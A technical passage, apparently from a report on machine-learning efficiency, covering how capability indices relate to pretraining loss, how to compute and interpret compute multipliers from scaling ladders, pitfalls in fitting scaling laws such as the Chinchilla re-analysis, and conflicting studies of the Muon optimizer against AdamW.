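A single number also hides differences between types of task. Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. The number also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, and that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress of recent years may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

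### Where loss and capability part

The scores for GPT-4o and o3 come from Kaplan's response to OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss. He used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's own scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
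|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a loss about 3 percent lower than o3's but scores 12 points less. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but no maximum. The difference in scores comes largely from reinforcement learning and partly from compute used after training, since o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

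These are a handful of models from two companies. Ivanov looked for the same effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. For each, he measured the base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and looked up the finished model's ECI score. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the loss and the release date, and it explains 90 percent of the variation in scores. Among models with the same base-model loss, the score rises by 6.9 points per year of release, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the open-weight frontier rose over the reasoning era, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

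The release date captures everything that improved over time and did not show in the loss, so the 52 percent should not be read as the share of progress due to post-training. The date's effect includes better reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models, more training on the kinds of task in the index, and contamination. The two rates also come from different groups, one from all 19 models and the other only from those at the frontier. The result held up when Ivanov varied the method, although it changed more when he restricted the sample to one laboratory. He is unsure whether it applies to closed models. If it does, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

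### A compute multiplier for post-training

A developer can still state a post-training gain as a compute multiplier, but this takes a curve of capability against compute for models built with one recipe. Ho and colleagues fitted one:

C_m = k ln F + b

Capability C can be modeled as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute, b reflects the quality of the algorithms, and k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. A capability gain of ΔC at fixed compute is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(ΔC/k).

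On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.51. By this estimate, matching o3 with GPT-4o's recipe would have taken exp(0.74/0.168), or about 80, times GPT-4o's training compute.

The figure is very rough. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which lowers the multiplier to 40, and the Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which raises it to about 480. The calculation also assumes that both models had the same pretraining compute. Their equal losses are evidence for this but don't prove it. The calculation leaves out o3's reinforcement learning too, and if that had doubled the total training compute, the multiplier would fall from 80 to 40. Noise in the index adds to the uncertainty. Since 22 points on Anthropic's version correspond to 0.74 units here, an error of three points changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.8.

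The formula assumes a straight line, so it returns a multiplier even when the real curve levels off below the target and the multiplier is undefined. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2024 will not learn who won an election in 2025, however much compute its developer adds. Loss also levels off, at a floor E. When α and β are both one third, the scaling exponent is one sixth, so each halving of the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. The compute required grows without limit as the target approaches the baseline's E, and no amount of compute reaches a target below it.

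Loss can also understate a model's capability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. No amount of compute would bring its loss down to that of even a poor baseline.

When the baseline never reaches the target, its largest run gives a lower bound on the compute multiplier. If the new recipe reaches the target with 5 units of compute and the baseline falls short with 50, the multiplier is more than 10. A developer can also choose an easier target that both recipes reach, or report the difference in scores at equal compute.

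### Matching the measure to the claim

The rule is to measure performance after the last stage of training that the claim covers, on material that neither recipe was built around. In practice this means:

| Claim | Measure | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture or optimizer makes pretraining more efficient | Held-out loss | Training data and tokenizer |
| A new tokenizer does | Bits per byte | The underlying text |
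| A new dataset does | Bits per byte on several outside texts, and benchmarks | Model recipe, and practice on the test tasks |
| A new post-training method makes a model more capable for its compute | Several benchmarks or an index | Base model, and compute spent on each answer |
| A finished model took less compute to build | Several benchmarks or an index | Testing conditions |

A multiplier measured on loss supports a claim about finished models only if someone has also given both base models the same post-training and compared the resulting models.

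## Comparing one technique with a baseline

With a way to count compute and a measure of performance, an experimenter can find out what a single technique is worth. The experiment has two arms: the baseline recipe, and the same recipe with the technique added. It runs as follows:

1. Fix the training data, the tokenizer and the test text, and use the same ones in both arms.
2. Tune both arms with equal effort.
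3. Train a scaling ladder in each arm, which is a series of compute-optimal runs at increasing budgets.
4. Fit the curve L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ) to each ladder.
5. Pick a loss ℓ that both ladders reached, solve each curve for the compute, and divide: M(ℓ) = C_old(ℓ)/C_new(ℓ). Repeat at several losses.
6. Forecast the loss of a larger run in each arm, then train both runs and compare.
7. Report the multiplier with the compute at which it holds, and with the error from random seeds and from the fit.

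### Giving both arms a fair chance

Copying a baseline's score from another paper saves the compute needed to train it, but the two models then differ in more than the technique. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) modified Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a more efficient substitute for standard attention, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text was 15.78 (lower is better). They also trained ordinary KDA themselves and got 15.73, so the modification did not improve perplexity on this test. If they had instead used the 16.81 that an earlier paper reported for ordinary KDA, the modification would have appeared to lower perplexity by 1.03. They suspect that a different gate in their version of ordinary KDA explains part of the gap between the two baseline scores.

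Tuning matters as much, because the best hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training, differ between architectures. One of the most important is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Chen and colleagues added one small operation to a standard transformer with 210 million parameters. The change lowered the loss by 0.014 with the settings they had tuned for the standard transformer, and by 0.022 with settings tuned for the modified one. Reusing the old settings all the way up the ladder also hid the fact that the gain grows with scale.

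Poor tuning of the baseline makes the new technique look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues used the small model's learning rate at every size, their new architectures looked better against the standard transformer than they did with properly scaled learning rates. The standard transformer needed the largest reduction in learning rate as it grew, so keeping the rate fixed hurt its performance the most.

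Tuning a technique and its baseline with equal effort takes many training runs. For each fixed architecture, Chen and colleagues tuned one setting at a time in two rounds of nine sweeps, with eight runs per sweep. This took 144 small runs, or 128 for the baseline, which has one fewer setting. They then trained five model sizes at each of five budgets to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and ran more sweeps to find how the learning rate should fall as model size increases.

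In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each optimizer, first in steps of two and then more finely. They fitted a formula to the five best values at each size and used it to set the learning rate for the largest models, where a search would have taken too much compute. The project took the equivalent of about 22 years on one Nvidia H100 chip.

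Differences in tuning and counting can change the shape of a scaling law. Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022) disagreed about how to split compute between parameters and data. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, re-analyses traced the disagreement to whether the compute count included the last layer, whether the parameter count included the embeddings, how long the learning rate took to warm up, and whether the optimizer's settings changed with scale.

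### From two ladders to a multiplier

Suppose the baseline's fitted curve has E = 1.8, A = 1.0 and γ = 0.15, with C0 = 10^20 FLOPs. One technique cuts A by 5 percent and changes nothing else. The multiplier is then

M = (1.0/0.95)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.41

at every loss. A different technique leaves A alone and raises γ to 0.155. To match a baseline run with compute C, it needs C0 × (C/C0)^(0.15/0.155), so the multiplier is

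M = (C/C0)^(1 − 0.15/0.155)

which is 1.0 at 10^20 FLOPs and rises by 7.7 percent with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Baseline compute | Baseline loss | Loss with A cut by 5% | Multiplier | Loss with γ = 0.155 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.795 | 3.695 | 1.41 | 3.842 | 0.86 |
| 10^20 | 2.800 | 2.750 | 1.41 | 2.800 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 2.301 | 2.276 | 1.41 | 2.290 | 1.16 |
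| 10^24 | 2.051 | 2.039 | 1.41 | 2.040 | 1.35 |

Lowering A gives a constant gain, because it saves the same share of compute at every scale. Raising γ gives an exponent gain, which is easy to miss in small-scale tests. A developer who tested the second technique only at 10^18 FLOPs would find it worse than the baseline and drop it, although by 10^24 FLOPs it saves about a quarter of the compute.

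It is hard to tell from losses alone which kind of gain a technique brings. When A falls by 5 percent, the multiplier stays constant, but the gap in loss between the two arms shrinks from 0.050 at 10^20 FLOPs to 0.013 at 10^24 because the curve flattens. The benefit can therefore seem to fade with scale when it hasn't.

For an exponent gain, the experimenter also has to state whether the scale is the compute of the baseline run or of the new recipe's run. The multiplier of 1.35 in the table is for a baseline run of 10^24 FLOPs. If the new recipe's run uses 10^24 FLOPs instead, the multiplier is 1.36. The difference is negligible here but grows with the gain.

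### What an error in the loss costs

The curve can also be written as ln(L − E) = ln A − γ ln(C/C0). A small error dL in the loss changes the left side by dL/(L − E), so the error in the logarithm of the compute has the size

d ln C ≈ dL / (γ(L − E))

The denominator shrinks as the loss approaches E, so the same noise in the loss produces a larger error in compute at larger scale. For the example's baseline, an error of 0.005 in the loss means an error of about 3 percent in compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 14 percent at 10^24. If both arms have independent errors of that size, the uncertainty in the multiplier at 10^24 is about 21 percent.

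When the gap in loss is small, the same formula gives the log of the multiplier, ln M, as roughly the gap divided by γ(L − E), the slope of the baseline's curve. This slope is the drop in loss for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute.

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, measured a gain small enough for noise to matter. Transformers usually track the order of tokens with a method called RoPE, which rotates some of the model's internal numbers at fixed speeds. LeRoPE adjusts these speeds during training, which adds 32 parameters. Karypis and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and found that at the largest size RoPE needs 3.4 percent more compute to match LeRoPE.

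At 217 million parameters, they trained each version with three random seeds, which determine the starting parameter values and the data order. Losses ranged from 2.9035 to 2.9053 with RoPE and from 2.8963 to 2.9001 with LeRoPE, and the average gap was 0.0066. Their fitted curve has a slope of about 0.13 at that point, so the gap is equivalent to about 5 percent of compute. The gap's standard deviation across seeds was 0.0019, or about 1.5 percent of compute.

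Using the same seeds in both arms is good practice because a lucky start may then help both. Karypis and colleagues write that this made their comparisons much more precise, but their results only partly support that. In the comparison with a slower-rotating version of RoPE, the standard deviation of the gap between arms was 0.0008, while unrelated seeds would have given about 0.0028. In the main comparison, it was only slightly lower than with unrelated seeds, at 0.0019 instead of 0.0021. Three seeds are too few to tell which case is typical.

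Each arm was trained once at the largest size. If the noise there is similar to that at 608 million parameters, the 3.4 percent gain has an error of about one percentage point, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### Reading between the rungs

A multiplier can be calculated without fitting a curve. Ferbach and colleagues connect the baseline's measured losses with straight lines and find the compute at which the line reaches the new recipe's loss. This piecewise interpolation needs no estimate of E and passes exactly through every measured run. They report that their new optimizer, ADANA, gains up to 40 percent over a tuned version of AdamW, a standard optimizer. By their definition, a 40 percent gain is a multiplier of 1.4, which saves 29 percent of the compute. The advantage of ADANA's best version grew with scale.

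This method overestimates the multiplier because loss curves are convex. Between two baseline runs, the true curve lies below the straight line connecting them, so the line overstates how much compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss.

The size of the overestimate depends on the distance between the runs and on the axes. In the example, the baseline runs are at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs. If a new recipe reaches a loss of 2.641, the matching point on the baseline's true curve is at 3.16 × 10^20 FLOPs.

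| Straight line drawn on | Compute read off | Overstatement | Overstatement if runs are only 2× apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute | 5.89 × 10^20 | 86% | 7% |
| Loss against log compute | 3.49 × 10^20 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Log loss against log compute | 3.38 × 10^20 | 7% | 0.6% |
| Log of (loss − E) against log compute | 3.16 × 10^20 | none | none |

A straight line on linear axes can greatly overstate a small gain, even close to a measured run. If the new recipe's true advantage at 10^20 FLOPs were 3.4 percent, that line would give an estimate of 15 percent, while a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis would give 4 percent.

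Ferbach and colleagues had nine model sizes, with neighboring budgets two to seven times apart, so interpolating on plain axes introduced little error. Karypis and colleagues had only five sizes, and their two smallest budgets are more than 30 times apart by the 6ND count, so they interpolated on log compute instead. They also fitted a curve as a check. At the three largest sizes, interpolation gave multipliers of 1.047, 1.032 and 1.034, and the fit gave 1.039, 1.039 and 1.031.

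The bias reverses beyond the end of the ladder. LeRoPE's largest model had a lower loss than any RoPE model, so Karypis and colleagues had to extend the last straight segment of RoPE's curve downward. The real curve flattens, so RoPE would need more compute than the extended line indicates, which makes 3.4 percent a conservative figure.

### How loosely a ladder fixes the curve

A fitted curve avoids these straight-line errors, but it requires estimating the floor E, which no one can observe directly. Over a short range of compute, a lower E with a smaller exponent γ gives almost the same curve. In the example, the curve with E = 1.5, γ = 0.115 and A = 1.31 stays within 0.014 of the true curve from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs, but differs from it by 0.10 at 10^24.

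In LeRoPE's ladder, the multiplier depends on the assumed loss floor, E. Karypis and colleagues found that any E from 0.3 to 1.0 fits the RoPE runs with a typical error below 0.006. At the largest size, the multiplier is 0.98 with E = 0.3, 1.03 with the best-fitting value of 0.64, and 1.12 with E = 1.0. The true multiplier can't be below one, because LeRoPE had the lower loss at every size. Fitting all their methods together with a shared E didn't narrow the range, since nearly parallel curves add little information about the floor. They conclude that only a wider range of scales would help. Ferbach and colleagues' exponent similarly ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the floor they assumed.

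The best-known scaling law went wrong at this step. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to their runs. The fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the image file of a published chart, taking each run's loss from the color of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

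| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original program averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. A Chinchilla lead author confirmed this. The printed paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13 percent for a run on 100 billion tokens.

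The two sets of constants describe largely the same runs but give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. With the best split, a loss of 1.95 takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs according to the original fit and 1.5 × 10^24 according to the new one. An experimenter who fitted one arm by each procedure would therefore find a sixfold gain even if both arms used the same recipe. A loss of 1.80 takes about 7 × 10^25 FLOPs according to the original fit, but is unreachable under the new fit because it is below that fit's floor.

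The error bars were also too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original study had fewer than 500. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew runs at random from the ladder, allowing repeats, fitted the curve to the draw, and repeated this thousands of times to see how much the exponent varied. Their 80 percent interval was about 0.05 wide.

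*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise independently and got an interval width of 0.045. It also reproduced the implausibly narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the finished fit, a common shortcut. The program then tends to stay near its starting point, so the estimates agree more closely than they should. The exponent was about 0.50 in this re-analysis, so the main finding, that model size and data should grow together, still held.

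Careful fitting doesn't remove the problem, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. Their algorithm finds all the nearly best curves by discarding every region of possible constants that it can prove fits too poorly. On an artificial ladder, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed 75-fold, at 300 times the compute of the largest run. On four real ladders, including Llama 3's and the recovered Chinchilla runs, the estimates differed by 14-fold to 146-fold among curves that fit at least as well as the one the usual search returned. The usual search had missed the best fit by 2 to 180 percent.

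These are worst cases for a single curve extrapolated far beyond its data. Part of the error cancels in a ratio of two curves if both arms use the same fitting procedure and the same E. Sharing E is reasonable when the models in both arms predict the same text, since this loss floor is supposed to be a property of the text.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, fitted a separate loss floor, E, for each architecture. They compared NESTOR, a design that sends tokens through different attention modules as well as different experts, with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model at four sizes. NESTOR had a lower E than the baseline on the same text, but some of that difference is probably an artifact, because fitting three constants to four runs leaves almost no data to check the fit. The multipliers of 1.13 to 1.29 are more reliable than the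 constants because Chu and colleagues calculated them at losses that NESTOR actually reached. The multipliers also depend on how they counted compute. NESTOR uses no more compute than the baseline at each size if the count includes attention, but 4 to 8 percent more if it doesn't.

Within the ladder's range, interpolation between closely spaced runs and a fitted curve should give similar multipliers, and an experimenter can report both. Beyond that range, only the fit is available. Its uncertainty should reflect a range of plausible loss floors as well as a bootstrap that repeats the search for the best fit on every draw.

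### A ladder for model growth

Chen and colleagues carried out most of this procedure in September 2026. Researchers had generally believed that a new architecture changes A and leaves γ alone, and this study set out to test that belief. All the models share one layout: an opening block of layers, a core, and a closing block. The variants differ in three ways:

- Some have a boundary operator, which normalizes the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the opening block.
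- Some pass the signal through the core more than once, either reusing the same weights (looping) or with separate weights for each pass.
- Some grow, starting with two passes through the core and switching to four partway through training.

Chen and colleagues paired the variants so that each pair differed in one respect. They trained seven or eight sizes of each on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, up to about 10^20 FLOPs. They interpolated between runs on logarithmic axes to get the multipliers. With budgets roughly a factor of two apart, that method adds very little bias.

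| Variant | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Standard transformer with boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two passes, separate weights, operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth with shared weights, operator | about 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth with separate weights, operator | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The boundary operator gives an exponent gain. It has a compute multiplier of 1.12 at the bottom of the ladder and 1.25 at the top when added to the standard transformer, and about 1.10 and 1.24 when added to the deeper version. Growth also gives an exponent gain, raising the two-pass model's multiplier by a factor of 1.09 at lower compute and 1.16 at higher compute. Giving each pass of that model its own weights gives a constant gain over sharing them, with a multiplier of 1.08 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.06 at 10^20.

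In the fitted curves, the exponent is 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for growth with separate weights. Each has a standard error below 0.001, assuming the shared floor is right. The interpolated multipliers are stronger evidence because they rise with scale and don't depend on any floor. Retuning the remaining settings changed the multipliers by at most about 3 percent, too little to explain the rise. The time savings on real hardware also grew with scale. Chen and colleagues didn't tune the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, and kept it the same for every model.

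To test the forecast, they then repeated the ladders for the standard transformer and for growth with separate weights on FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version of the dataset, and trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters at eight times the largest compute in the fit. The model scored 0.3865 on CORE, the set of benchmarks, against a forecast of 0.3837. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast.

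Chen and colleagues count the loss as a success, and it does support the claim that the gain persists. But it beat the forecast by 0.03, which is a large amount at that scale. Judging by the slope of their smaller runs, that is equivalent to a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 in compute. They also didn't train a standard transformer of that size, so their multiplier of 1.8 for this budget compares two extrapolated curves. That multiplier is about right if a standard transformer would have beaten its own forecast by as much, but the true figure is closer to 2.6 if it would only have matched its forecast.

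Their projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs is for 100,000 times more compute than the largest run in the ladder. It depends on a difference of 0.005 between two exponents, which raises the multiplier by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. If both exponents had standard errors of 0.001, the range within one standard error would be 2.3 to 3.1, without allowing for uncertainty in the floor or a change in the trend.

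Chen and colleagues' estimates also separate the sources of the grown model's roughly twentyfold compute advantage over GPT-3 on CORE. Their standard transformer would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times the grown model's compute to reach GPT-3's scores. An ordinary transformer with their data, optimizer and tuning is therefore already five to eight times as compute-efficient as GPT-3, without a boundary operator or growth. For a developer who already trains a well-tuned transformer on good data, the relevant figure is the 1.8.

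## How gains change with tuning and scale

A measured gain often shrinks when another group repeats the comparison or trains a larger model. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did help were minor or had been developed in that codebase. They did not retune the hyperparameters for each change, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures.

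Optimizers are now the best-studied case. Several groups have tested Muon, a recent optimizer, against AdamW, the long-standing default. For models of about a billion parameters, their estimates of Muon's compute multiplier range from 1.1 to 2.

### What AdamW and Muon do

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter w, one of its gradient (m), which measures how the loss responds to that parameter, and one of the gradient's square (v). Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it changes the parameter by

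Δw = −η(m/√v + λw)

where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v lets parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. The term λw is weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step.

AdamW handles each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to large matrices. Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's gradient, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V describe a set of independent directions, and Σ holds the strength of the gradient in each. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and uses UVᵀ as its step, so a few strong directions can't dominate the training. Exact factoring is slow, so Muon repeats a cheap formula five times, which changes each strength s to

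3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Two directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.1 end up at 0.70 and 0.71. When Muon is used, AdamW still updates the embeddings and the output head.

### How a small gain comes to look large

The most common cause of overstated gains is a poorly tuned baseline. Many optimizer studies trained AdamW with a learning rate copied from GPT-3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues found that tuning this one setting made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore show a twofold gain over the copied recipe without being any better than tuned AdamW. The paper lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed speedups over AdamW, and eight of the claims are twofold. SOAP, which applies AdamW's rule in rotated coordinates, had a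 claimed speedup of 1.4 times. Its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claim came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Comparing two methods at the same settings can still give a misleading result. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) examined a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, the variant beat ordinary Muon by 0.035 bits per byte, a multiplier of 1.52. When each version was tuned separately, the gap fell to 0.0026 and the multiplier to 1.03. The shared product of learning rate and weight decay was about five times too high for ordinary Muon and about four times too high for the variant, and excessive weight decay favors any method that reduces it.

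Hyperparameters carried over from another model size cause a similar error. Xin used the best settings at two small sizes to predict the best settings at a larger one, and the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte in one arm and 0.0020 in the other, compared with a gap of 0.0051 between the tuned arms.

An optimizer's apparent gain also depends on when in the run it is measured. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which lets the parameters settle and makes the loss drop quickly. Some optimizers benefit from this more than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

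Chance also inflates reported gains when developers test many changes and report only the winners. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes that do nothing, and noise from the random seed gives each measured gain an error of 1.5 percent of compute, as in the LeRoPE runs. On average, the best of the 20 will look 2.8 percent better than the baseline, and the best of 100 would look 3.8 percent better. Retraining the winner and the baseline with new seeds removes this bias.

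Xin retrained both tuned versions with four seeds, and the variant did better every time, so its small gain at that size is probably real. The tuned gap also grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the models became eight times larger, while the untuned gap shrank. The larger sizes had only one seed each, so this growth is only about twice what seed noise would produce, and the largest model had just 15 million active parameters. Still, the experiment shows that tuning can remove most of a gain and leave a remainder that matters more at scale.

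### The twofold claim for Muon

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot made the claim that brought Muon to wide attention. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2. The original Muon had no weight decay on its matrices, and its advantage faded in larger models as some weights grew too large. The researchers first added weight decay to fix this, and they also rescaled Muon's steps to the typical size of AdamW's.

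They then trained five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with compute-optimal amounts of data. They searched a grid of hyperparameters for AdamW and reused the best ones for Muon. Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's training FLOPs to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.9. This FLOP count excludes Muon's own computations, but they report that an optimizer usually takes 1 to 3 percent as long as the forward and backward passes. For a run the size of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model, *Dion* (2025) gives Muon's theoretical overhead as 0.5 percent, but says the actual overhead is higher because existing software repeats some of the work on several chips.

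An undertuned baseline doesn't easily explain this result, since AdamW got the search and Muon got AdamW's leftovers. But the fitted curves give a reason not to extend the figure to larger runs:

L_Muon = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

L_AdamW = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

The losses are realistic if C is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs each). Setting the two losses equal gives a multiplier of 2.09 × C^(−0.037), where C is Muon's compute. The multiplier is 2.2 for the smallest model and 2.0 for the largest, and it falls by about 8 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. At Kimi K2's budget it would be 1.4, but this projection is very rough because the exponents have only two significant digits and the curves have no loss floor. Even so, the study behind the twofold figure does not support a constant twofold gain.

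Liu and colleagues also trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.24 billion active parameters, and a matching model that used AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a coding test and 19.8 on a mathematics test, while the AdamW model scored 29.3 and 16.1. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two were almost equal, at 60.4 and 60.2. The comparison came early in the published schedule of 5.7 trillion tokens, when the learning rate was still set to 89 percent of its peak, so the final ranking could have been different.

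### Two re-tests with equal tuning

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. At larger sizes, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated those values with a fitted formula.

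Muon's multiplier was 1.3 to 1.4 for the smallest model and about 1.1 for the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters and the longest training, models trained with Muon averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks, and those trained with AdamW averaged 67.2. A scaling law fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Muon led in shorter runs, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount of training data.

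Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models, including dense ones of 124 to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 chip-hours. They tuned each optimizer on close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, then mostly kept those settings for longer runs. At 720 million parameters, the clear winners were AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient. Muon performed consistently with weight decay on all its parameters, but much worse without it. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs at this size, but AdamW overtook it in the longest.

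Semenov and colleagues also showed that common default settings can change which optimizer performs better. Many codebases lower the learning rate to 10 percent of its peak, apply very little weight decay, and add an extra penalty term to the loss. SOAP's inventors had used such settings and found that SOAP beat AdamW. When Semenov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 1 percent of its peak, raised the weight decay, and dropped the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP at 583 million parameters.

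Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Muon largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favors optimizers that average out noise. Consistent with this, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon keeps its data efficiency at large batch sizes better than AdamW does. The best learning rates that Wen and colleagues found at 520 million parameters were also two to eight times those that Semenov and colleagues used at 720 million.

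### A steady gain of 40 percent

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon's gain seems to fade because experimenters scale its hyperparameters incorrectly. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo all kept a multiplier of about 1.4 at every size.

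The explanation depends on a model's width, the number of values it carries for each token. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. They found that this fraction should be inversely proportional to width. AdamW's best learning rate already falls with width, so experimenters can leave λ unchanged. Muon's best learning rate for most matrices stays about the same, so they have to lower λ. If a model is three times as wide and λ doesn't change, the decay is about right for AdamW but three times too strong for Muon. This error grows with model size, so in the results it looks the same as a gain that shrinks with scale.

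When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay with rules that suit AdamW, its multiplier fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters, close to the figure that Wen and colleagues had found. Wen and colleagues may also have scaled Muon's hyperparameters incorrectly in their re-test. They treated its weight decay as insensitive to scale because one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case they checked, none of them larger than 520 million parameters. They ran a full check of the extrapolated hyperparameters at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models for all four optimizers by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement.

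Weight decay is the best explanation so far for the difference between these two studies, because batch size and training length don't explain it. Qiu and colleagues found the larger gain even though they used batches of about 130,000 tokens, which should have hurt Muon, and Wen and colleagues found that the gain rises with the amount of data. Weight decay may not be the only explanation, however. Ferbach and colleagues, who also tuned each optimizer's learning rate separately but used even smaller batches of about 65,000 tokens, found that Muon beat AdamW by a margin that shrank as the models grew.

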